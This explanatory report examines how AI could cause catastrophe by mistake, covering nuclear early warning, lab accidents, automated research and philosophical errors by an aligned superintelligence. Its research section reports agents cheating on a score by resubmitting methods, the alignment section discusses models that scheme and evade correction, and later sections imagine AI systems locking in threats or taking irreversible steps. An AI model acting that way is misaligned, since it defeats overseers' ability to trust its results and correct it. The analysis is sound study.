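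Cyber operations could leave less time to resolve a mistake. If an autonomous system malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions and interfered with a rival's nuclear command network, the rival might have only minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

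### Would people question the machine?

Automation bias could also weaken human control of military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in a military identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

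The participants were members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently. A later experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. *AI nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis that reported automation bias in a situation closer to Petrov's, where an AI system indicated that a nuclear attack was likely.

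*Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) points out that people can also trust an algorithm too little. In a warning centre, an officer's distrust would help if the AI raised a false alarm, but it would do harm if the AI correctly identified an alarm as false and the officer ignored the AI.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such pledge; Israel and North Korea have not.

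CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help one government explain an accident before the other responds. But War on the Rocks notes that the AI measures include no means of enforcing or verifying them.

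The two leaders went further on 19 November 2026, when, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that a meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the same day produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

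### What is human control worth in a few minutes?

A government can promise that a person will make the decision and still let AI shape the information that person receives. Suppose a president has five minutes to decide and sees only a single assessment, which gives 97% confidence that an attack is under way. If an AI system has already combined the satellite and radar data, the president can't see whether one sensor's data conflicts with the rest. The president formally controls the decision but has little basis for rejecting the system's conclusion.

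Brzezinski and Petrov had more ways to check the warnings they received. Brzezinski could wait for reports from other warning systems, and Petrov knew the weaknesses of his satellites and had his own idea of what an attack would look like. A warning centre could preserve this kind of independent check by keeping at least one sensor's data outside the AI system and showing officers any disagreement between sensors. It could also train officers with realistic false alarms, including some in which the AI reports an attack with high confidence.

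Having more time to check a warning would help even more. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate, so it doesn't have to launch on a warning. The nuclear policy researcher Bruce Blair argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was still in progress. Critics of this approach want to take land-based missiles off high alert, so that a false alarm can't lead to an almost immediate launch.

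The Soviet Union partly automated its response instead. Its Perimeter system could start a retaliatory strike if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker still had to act. Such a system can make it easier for leaders to wait, because they know retaliation will follow even if they die. But it also creates a new way for an error to cause a launch.

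Many nuclear powers can wait before launching because they have submarines that an enemy can't find. Vaddi and McGuire, the former officials in ChinaTalk's discussion, consider whether future AI could find them. If leaders came to believe their submarines could be found, they would have a stronger reason to launch on a warning, even if AI had also made false warnings rarer.

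## Could AI-accelerated research discover or release something dangerous by accident?

Research can cause harm on a scale that nobody planned, and AI systems are doing a growing share of it. Even Shah and colleagues, who expect little severe harm from mistakes, make an exception for research that produces a harmful technology. Several different errors could lead to such harm:

- Researchers discover or build something dangerous without realising that it is dangerous.
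- They know that an experiment carries a risk, but they underestimate it.
- They understand the danger well enough, but something escapes from the laboratory.

In the best-known cases so far, the errors were all human, so the evidence about AI is mostly indirect.

### Dangers that nobody has noticed

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are technologies that mostly help people and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals, or each other, from doing dangerous things. A critical reply, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, quotes his threshold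 for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or something equally bad. Fifteen percent is over a billion people, far more than a mass catastrophe requires.

Most of Bostrom's scenarios involve people who want to cause destruction or states under pressure to strike first, so they belong under misuse or structural risk. But in one of his categories, the first people to use a technology with a hidden risk devastate civilisation by accident.

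Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but this is weak evidence about the balls that remain. Suppose there have been 10,000 major inventions, an invented number. By the rule of three, as many as 3 in 10,000 of the remaining ones could be black, and the next 1,000 inventions would then carry a risk of up to

1 − 0.9997^1000 ≈ 26%

The true risk could also be zero. Luck may have helped us avoid a catastrophe so far. As Bostrom points out in an essay he co-wrote for Aeon, nuclear weapons could have been much easier to make.

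Mirror life is the best example of scientists noticing such a danger in time. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and 37 co-authors (2024) warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Such bacteria might resist many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody can build them yet, but two of the paper's authors wrote in Think Global Health that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years. They also wrote that some signatories had spent years working towards the technology.

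The warning led other scientists to examine the findings at further meetings. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms, though its recommendations are not binding.

The case shows that scientists can recognise a hazard before it exists and turn against their own project, but also that experts can work towards a dangerous goal for years before they see the problem. Recognising it took knowledge of immune systems and ecology as well as cell construction. An AI system with broad knowledge might have made the connection sooner, but only if it routinely looked for hazards or someone had asked it to. We can't infer from one success how often scientists miss such dangers, because dangers that everyone has missed go unrecorded.

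### Experiments that go further than expected

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Sources differ on the predicted yield. Brookings gives five to six megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives six to seven, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives four to eight. The actual yield was nearly double even the highest of these figures.

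The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out the energy from one form of lithium in the fuel, which turned out to supply much of the total. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo*, the official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

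Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. If ignition had been possible and an error had led them to rule it out, testing the bomb could have killed everyone.

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with safety calculations. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

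P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of this comes from the possible flaw, so a revised report that claimed a risk of one in a trillion would be hardly more reassuring.

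A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many papers with serious flaws are never retracted. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that were one in a million, the total risk would be about one in 500 million, which is close to the report's estimate.

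The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had this kind of flaw. One analysis put the risk that collisions would create a form of matter that destroys the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, much larger than the estimated risk.

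The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only observe this on a planet that has survived. The gap turned out to be harmless, because their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

A second argument helps a great deal if its flaws are unrelated to the first one's. AI makes a second check easy to get, but another copy of the model that wrote the first argument may well make the same error.

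### Escapes from laboratories

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 flu that had disappeared 20 years earlier began to spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950. Flu viruses normally change as they circulate, so someone had probably kept this one in storage. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had no immunity, and their illness was usually mild. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but a commonly cited figure is 700,000, which would be close to a mass catastrophe.

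Scientists disagree about how certain the cause is. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats accidental release as established. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial most likely, while *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* says only that researchers have surmised a laboratory release. If the virus came from a vaccine trial, the main error was misjudging an experiment, and containment may have worked as planned.

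Accident rates are also uncertain, partly because laboratories report their own accidents. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used American records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, even if no infection went unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a year of work on a dangerous, highly transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic.

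The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose team did this kind of research, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an outbreak would happen less than once every 33 billion years.

The formula for flawed arguments gives good reason to distrust Fouchier's figure of about 3 in 100 billion per year. If his argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates is right in that case, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per year. That is over 3,000 times his figure but still far below theirs. The formula has little effect on their estimates, because a small chance of error matters much less when the claimed risk is already fairly high.

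### How much research can AI do on its own?

AI systems already run some physical experiments with little human help. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared the materials, and the goal was easy to measure.

Judging a result can be harder than producing it. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because its automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The mistake did little harm, but a laboratory that misidentifies its products may also fail to detect a hazardous one.

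Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for very different kinds of AI research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it at Anthropic to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their scores. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

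In the study, 28 researchers with AI safety experience also proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. One agent had tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

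The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects are too few to measure a success rate. Newer models may do better. But the difference between the studies makes sense, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve, while the other study's agents had to decide for themselves what counted as an answer.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents often gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' bad conclusions therefore look like honest mistakes. This is less true of the 2.4% of attempts in which Anthropic's agents cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

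### Does faster research mean more risk?

In simple terms,

risk per year ≈ discoveries per year × risk per discovery

If AI made discoveries ten times as frequent without changing how dangerous each one is, the yearly risk would be ten times as high. But the total risk from any given set of discoveries would be the same, because humanity would make the same discoveries sooner.

AI could raise or lower the risk per discovery. It could replace some dangerous experiments with simulations, and a robot can't catch an infection from a sample. But in an automated laboratory, nobody may be in the room to notice a spill. AI could also produce safety arguments faster than people can check them. If AI systems proposed 10,000 experiments a year, each with a claimed risk of one in a billion, the claimed total would be 1 in 100,000. If the arguments were flawed and the true risk of each experiment were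 one in a million, the total would be about 1 in 100.

Speed also leaves less time to react. Suppose a dangerous technology is 20 years away, and scientists need four years to notice the danger and one more to agree on limits. That leaves plenty of time. If AI makes the technology possible in two years but scientists take as long as before to notice and agree, the limits come three years too late. If AI also helps them notice the danger ten times faster, in about five months, the limits arrive in time even if agreement still takes a year. But if agreement takes four years, as it might when governments are involved, the limits come too late even with the faster warning.

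There is some evidence that AI can recognise problems without acting on them sensibly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that human experts later criticised. But they listed the worst flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. A research agent that responded this way to a warning about a dangerous experiment would note the hazard and run the experiment anyway.

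### Mistakes in AI safety research

AI companies hope to use AI systems to research how to make more powerful successors safe. If that research is wrong but convincing, people could trust an unsafe system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't secretly working against their developers.

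The danger depends on how people can evaluate the work. Some research has a clear measure of success, such as a test score. Carlsmith also expects ordinary scientific work to be fairly easy to evaluate, because others can repeat an experiment or check the mathematics. He is more worried about conceptual questions, such as whether a system that behaved well in tests would still do so once it had real power. Experts can do little more than think about these questions, and philosophy and futurism have a much weaker record of progress than physics.

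*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this argument. It argues that AI research could be harder to check than human research for several reasons. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make errors that no human would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training may repeat each other's errors, and they can produce far more papers than people can read carefully.

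Even if every paper is sound on its own terms, people can combine them badly. Suppose a developer starts out thinking a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, that is, of secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then each provide evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading all ten, the developer still sees a 10% chance that they rely on the same false assumption and show nothing. The probability is then

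0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

about 50 times as high. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the false assumption. In this case, Bowkis and colleagues point out, the decisive experiment may be deploying the model, and a misaligned system might not give people a chance to correct the error.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is a real chance of success. AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for checking research, and people could then use the improved methods on the harder questions. Companies also have a commercial need for good ways to evaluate AI research.

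Anthropic's results offer some support for this plan. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a set of alignment audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the audits covered only ten known faults, and the agents had no score to improve for faults nobody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents drew unsupported conclusions, which shows how they can go wrong on such work, though the experts noticed.

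A catastrophe that resulted from this kind of error would be partly a mistake and partly misalignment. The research system might honestly conclude that its successor was safe, and the developer might deploy it in good faith, but the successor would then do the damage by knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. If catastrophes were classified by their final cause, this one would count entirely as misalignment, although better research could have prevented it. Under Shah and colleagues' test, even the research error might count as misalignment if training had taught the system to produce convincing but false conclusions.

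Human researchers could also wrongly declare a successor safe, so automating the research adds risk only if AI systems make such errors more often or people catch fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, so that the examiners know the right answers. This could show how often the agents' judgement fails on problems that people have already solved, but aligning a system more capable than any human may require judgements that nobody can check this way.

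## Could an aligned superintelligence make a philosophical mistake that cannot be corrected?

Suppose developers build a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) that sincerely tries to do what its operators want. It could still be wrong about what is worth doing. Such a system might settle other planets, create new kinds of minds or make binding agreements with other AI systems. The right choice in each case depends partly on philosophical questions that people have never answered. Acting on a wrong answer could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

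### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. These include whether it is better to have more people or happier ones, how a rational agent should make decisions, and which beings are conscious. An AI system that was wrong about consciousness could fill the galaxy with digital people who seemed to thrive but experienced nothing. It could also make the opposite error and simulate people in detail to test its plans, without realising that the simulations suffered.

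Dai lists five ways in which AI could still go well:

- People solve all the important philosophical problems first and program the answers into the AI.
- People solve "metaphilosophy", meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of people.
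- Humanity halts technological progress before it settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
- AI systems remain open to correction by their users, enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, and nothing disastrous happens in the meantime.

He thinks competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong.

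One critic called this an argument from lack of imagination, since there may be approaches nobody has thought of. Dai replied that when people have worked on a problem for years and every plausible approach looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. The critic also pointed out that physicists made quantum electrodynamics extraordinarily precise without resolving its mathematical inconsistencies. AI developers might likewise manage well enough without settling the foundations of ethics.

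Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this but didn't think people who want to reduce existential risk should rely on it.

### Why engineering skill may not carry over

A philosopher whose theory is wrong may never find out, because philosophy has no equivalent of the cracked bridge that eventually exposes an engineer's mistake. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* describes philosophy as the typical example of a field where nobody has access to the true answers or an agreed method for reaching them. Carlsmith's worry about conceptual safety research applies here too, because developers have no test that can score a theory of value.

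Commercial incentives may also favour engineering over philosophy. Dai expects developers to invest more in technical ability because customers will pay more for it, so AI systems could end up weaker at philosophy, relative to their technical skill, than people are. If AI made technology advance 100 times as fast and philosophy ten times as fast, a decade would bring a thousand years of technical progress but only a hundred years of philosophical progress.

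Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's safety plan, suggested in reply that the gap between AI's technical and philosophical ability might shrink. He reasoned that animals can solve some technical problems but can't do philosophy at all, and people are only just capable of it, so AI may have more room to improve at philosophy. He called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong". Dai's case also depends on a forecast about what developers will do, and neither side has much data. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a more recent interview with Dai, still treats as an open question whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

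### Total or average welfare?

Population ethics is the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. On the total view, the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare. On the average view, it is the one with the highest welfare per person. In this invented example, an AI system has enough resources for any of three futures:

| Future | People | Welfare per person | Total | Average |
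|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and happy | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion | 90 |
| Huge and barely happy | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 |
| Half the resources for each | 5.005 trillion | 90 for 5 billion, 1 for the rest | 5.45 trillion | 1.09 |

If the total view is right, the small future has 9% of the value of the huge one, and if the average view is right, the huge future has about 1% of the value of the small one. So an AI that confidently acted on the wrong view would lose more than 90% of the possible value, which would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here.

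Neither view is easy to accept. The total view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". On the average view, adding people who suffer can be better than adding happy people. If 10 billion people have a welfare of 90, adding a million people who suffer at −10 lowers the average only to about 89.99, while adding another 10 billion happy people at 80 lowers it to 85.

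An unsure AI system might split the resources as a compromise. This preserves more than half of the value on the total view, but almost none on the average view, because the huge population mostly determines the average. A better strategy might be to start with the small future and leave most of the resources unused, because a small population can grow later, but nobody can ethically reduce ten trillion people to ten billion. This strategy requires an AI that knows the question is open, and it fails if someone else takes the unused resources.

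### Commitment races

An AI could also make a permanent mistake when bargaining with another AI. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that each gain by committing first. The simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash.

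Say that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point and the other gains 1, that neither gains or loses if both swerve, and that a crash costs each of them 100. Let q be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out his wheel without her having noticed yet. If she waits, she will see what he has done in time to swerve. Throwing out her own wheel is then the better choice if

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−100) > (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1)

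which is true only if q is below 1%. If both drivers wrongly believe that the other is almost certainly still undecided, both throw out their wheels and they crash. More thought might have corrected the error, but each was afraid that the other would use the time to commit first.

Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their standards of fairness differ slightly. For instance, one might consider 55 of 100 units of a resource its fair share, while the other considers 50 its own. Because these claims add up to 105 units, each system sees the other's claim as bullying, and they end up locked into a war that neither wanted. Both could be perfectly aligned with their operators.

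Kokotajlo argues that even a system clever enough to be dangerous might not foresee this problem, because it is under pressure to commit before it has thought enough and may do so while it is less wise than it will later become. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but AI systems may be more likely to. Unlike a person who swears lifelong revenge, an AI system could change its own code to make relenting impossible. Powerful AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one, and he did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

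Proposed solutions have had mixed results. One is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can withdraw, though this could start new races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first argued that an agent could avoid the problem by committing itself before predicting what the other side would do. Within days, in April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands, like the five units above, from escalating into disaster.

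### What tests of decision theory can show

Researchers can already examine how AI systems reason about some of these questions. Many tests build on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has placed a closed box beside an open one that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking one box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

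The puzzle has become more practical because copies of one AI model may have to deal with each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, let both players gain 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. If s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, then under EDT

value of cooperating = s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1) = 2s − 1

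value of defecting = s × 0 + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − 2s

so you should cooperate if s is above 75%. Under CDT you should defect whatever s is, even against an exact copy of yourself.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which neither theory would recommend. Three models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so they may have been reacting partly to the mere mention of similarity. Each result is based on only ten answers.

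Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a broader test, DTBench, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a theory implies in a particular case. Another 130 questions ask which choice the model favours and have no agreed answers. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

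The link between capability and EDT doesn't show that EDT is correct, because the models may have absorbed the opinions of people who write about decision theory online. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* raises this possibility after an informal test in which the major models all gave the same answers to three contested puzzles, including Newcomb's problem. The link is also much stronger among Anthropic's models (a correlation of 0.97) than among OpenAI's (0.55), so differences in training may explain part of it. Claude Fable 5 has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

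Training can accidentally change which decision theory a model thinks is correct. In a small experiment, training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself made it 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory. The training rewarded each attempt for scoring better than the others in its group, which favoured defection. Real training is less extreme, but a superintelligence could acquire its decision theory in a similar way, without anyone choosing it.

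The attitude questions are also imperfect measures of what a model believes. Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's researchers, gives an example in which an assistant notices that a new AI program will learn to act on CDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as the CDT answer, although a supporter of EDT could easily give the same answer.

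### Could AI become a better philosopher than people?

A superintelligence might surpass people at philosophy, as computers already do at chess. If so, it could notice mistakes that we would make, and it would be sensible to leave the hard questions to it. But it would be hard to know when this had happened, because there is no agreed way to measure philosophical skill.

Researchers have started to test how well models reason when they can't get practical feedback. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines DTBench with two other benchmarks of this kind of reasoning. According to Epoch AI, models taking one of these, LMCA, rate 1,461 arguments against various philosophical and strategic positions, and their ratings are compared with those of experts. Nobody has to decide which position is true, because people can often agree that an argument is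 bad even when they disagree about its conclusion. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues test whether models can apply a moral principle step by step. They point out that most tests of AI moral reasoning measure only whether a model's values match people's.

Comparison with experts works well for finding models that are worse than the experts, but not for finding ones that are better. Imagine that experts correctly judge 80% of a set of arguments as good or bad, while an AI judges 95% correctly and makes its errors independently of theirs. The AI will agree with the experts on

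0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

of the arguments. A second AI that copies the experts, including their errors, will agree on 100% and look like the better philosopher. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks whether expert ratings could also be used to train models. If they can, the training might raise a weak model to the experts' level while teaching a strong one to repeat their mistakes.

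Dai hopes that progress in metaphilosophy would let an AI tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. A critic responding to his *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) considers the concept hopelessly broad, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing metaphilosophy. Even if the goal is clear, working out how to do philosophy well is itself a philosophical problem, so it may be no easier than the others.

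### Would an aligned AI keep its options open?

An aligned AI may not need to be a great philosopher if it knows that questions such as population ethics are unsettled, because it can then avoid permanent choices and consult people. Christiano's approach relies partly on such caution. When critics pressed him, he agreed that an aligned AI could make a catastrophic moral error, including one that a philosophically sophisticated person would avoid. He said that ruling out such errors completely would require knowing every relevant moral fact, but he did not expect such an AI to be clearly more dangerous than a typical human assistant.

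His critics doubt that an AI could reliably tell which choices need caution, because whether an action is reversible depends on what matters morally. Deleting a simulation and rerunning it from the start restores everything if the simulated people are not conscious, but the deletion may kill them if they are. An AI that was sure they were not conscious would consider the deletion reversible and have no reason to ask first.

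One critic describes a well-intentioned AI that becomes convinced it is living in a simulation and takes a catastrophic, irreversible step because it believes its operator in that simulated world would approve. The usual defence, that an aligned AI would predict its operator's veto and stop, fails here because the AI's prediction is about the wrong world. Defenders accept that flawed reasoning could lead to catastrophe in this way but see no argument that it is likely.

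People make moral errors too, so consulting them can also go wrong. An AI that had deferred to educated opinion in 1700 might have helped to preserve slavery. Dai also worries that an AI could change its operator's values merely by asking questions. An honest AI might make a wrong but extremely convincing moral argument, which the operator's next answer would then reflect.

In his exchange with Dai, Shah was optimistic that overseers who cared about philosophy would think about this danger and tell the AI to be careful. If the AI suspected a question would do harm, it could help people develop a theory of how values become corrupted before asking it. Dai replied that competition will push companies to give users what they want, including users who care little about philosophy or risk. If companies answered only to a few wise overseers instead, those people would have great power, which could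 corrupt them in other ways. Shah agreed that these were reasons not to assume the approach will simply work, but he still found it the most promising.

### A long reflection

Another reply is that humanity could postpone the permanent choices. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", a period in which people who are already safe from extinction take as long as they need to work out what kind of future they want. Dai, who lists this as the fourth route, thinks it would probably have to last at least a hundred years.

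Waiting may do very little harm in itself. The universe will still contain an enormous number of stars in a thousand years, so even a small improvement in the final decision could justify the delay. The larger danger is competition, because a country or company that starts settling space while the others are still thinking may make the choice for everyone.

A pause would therefore have to be extremely stable. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse would have to be about 1 in 10 million. No human institution has a track record long enough to support an estimate that low. An AI system might enforce the pause more reliably, but people would have to give it great power before they had answered the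 questions that the pause was meant to settle.

Some choices also can't wait. People have to decide how to treat AI systems that might be conscious as soon as they build them, and putting off the decision means treating them as property in the meantime. The rules of the reflection would also make some answers more likely, for example by determining who takes part and whether they may alter their own minds. A shorter pause, limited to the few choices that are clearly permanent, such as claiming distant resources, looks more achievable.

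### An error that nobody could ever recognise

If an AI chose the huge, barely happy future and all ten trillion people in it believed that it had chosen well, moral realists could still call the choice a mistake, because they think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. The arsenic in Bangladesh's wells was poisonous before anybody tested for it, and on a realist view a moral error can likewise go undetected. Incident reports could not reveal such an error, so researchers would have to estimate its probability from argument alone.

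Anti-realists, who deny that moral truths exist independently of people's attitudes, can disagree about whether the AI made a mistake. Some think a choice is right if people would endorse it after learning all the facts and reflecting carefully. On this view, the AI made a mistake if such reflection would have led people to reject the huge future, even though nobody ever did reflect. If people would have reached different conclusions, there may be no single answer that the AI got wrong. A stricter anti-realist might say that the AI made no moral mistake, though many people alive today would have hated the result.

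Anti-realism doesn't make it safer to leave these choices to an AI. If there is no correct answer, greater intelligence can't settle whose ideals should shape the future, and people have more reason to decide that themselves. Forethought asks whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions that let different communities live by different values would limit the damage from any one error, although they couldn't satisfy both the total and the average view.

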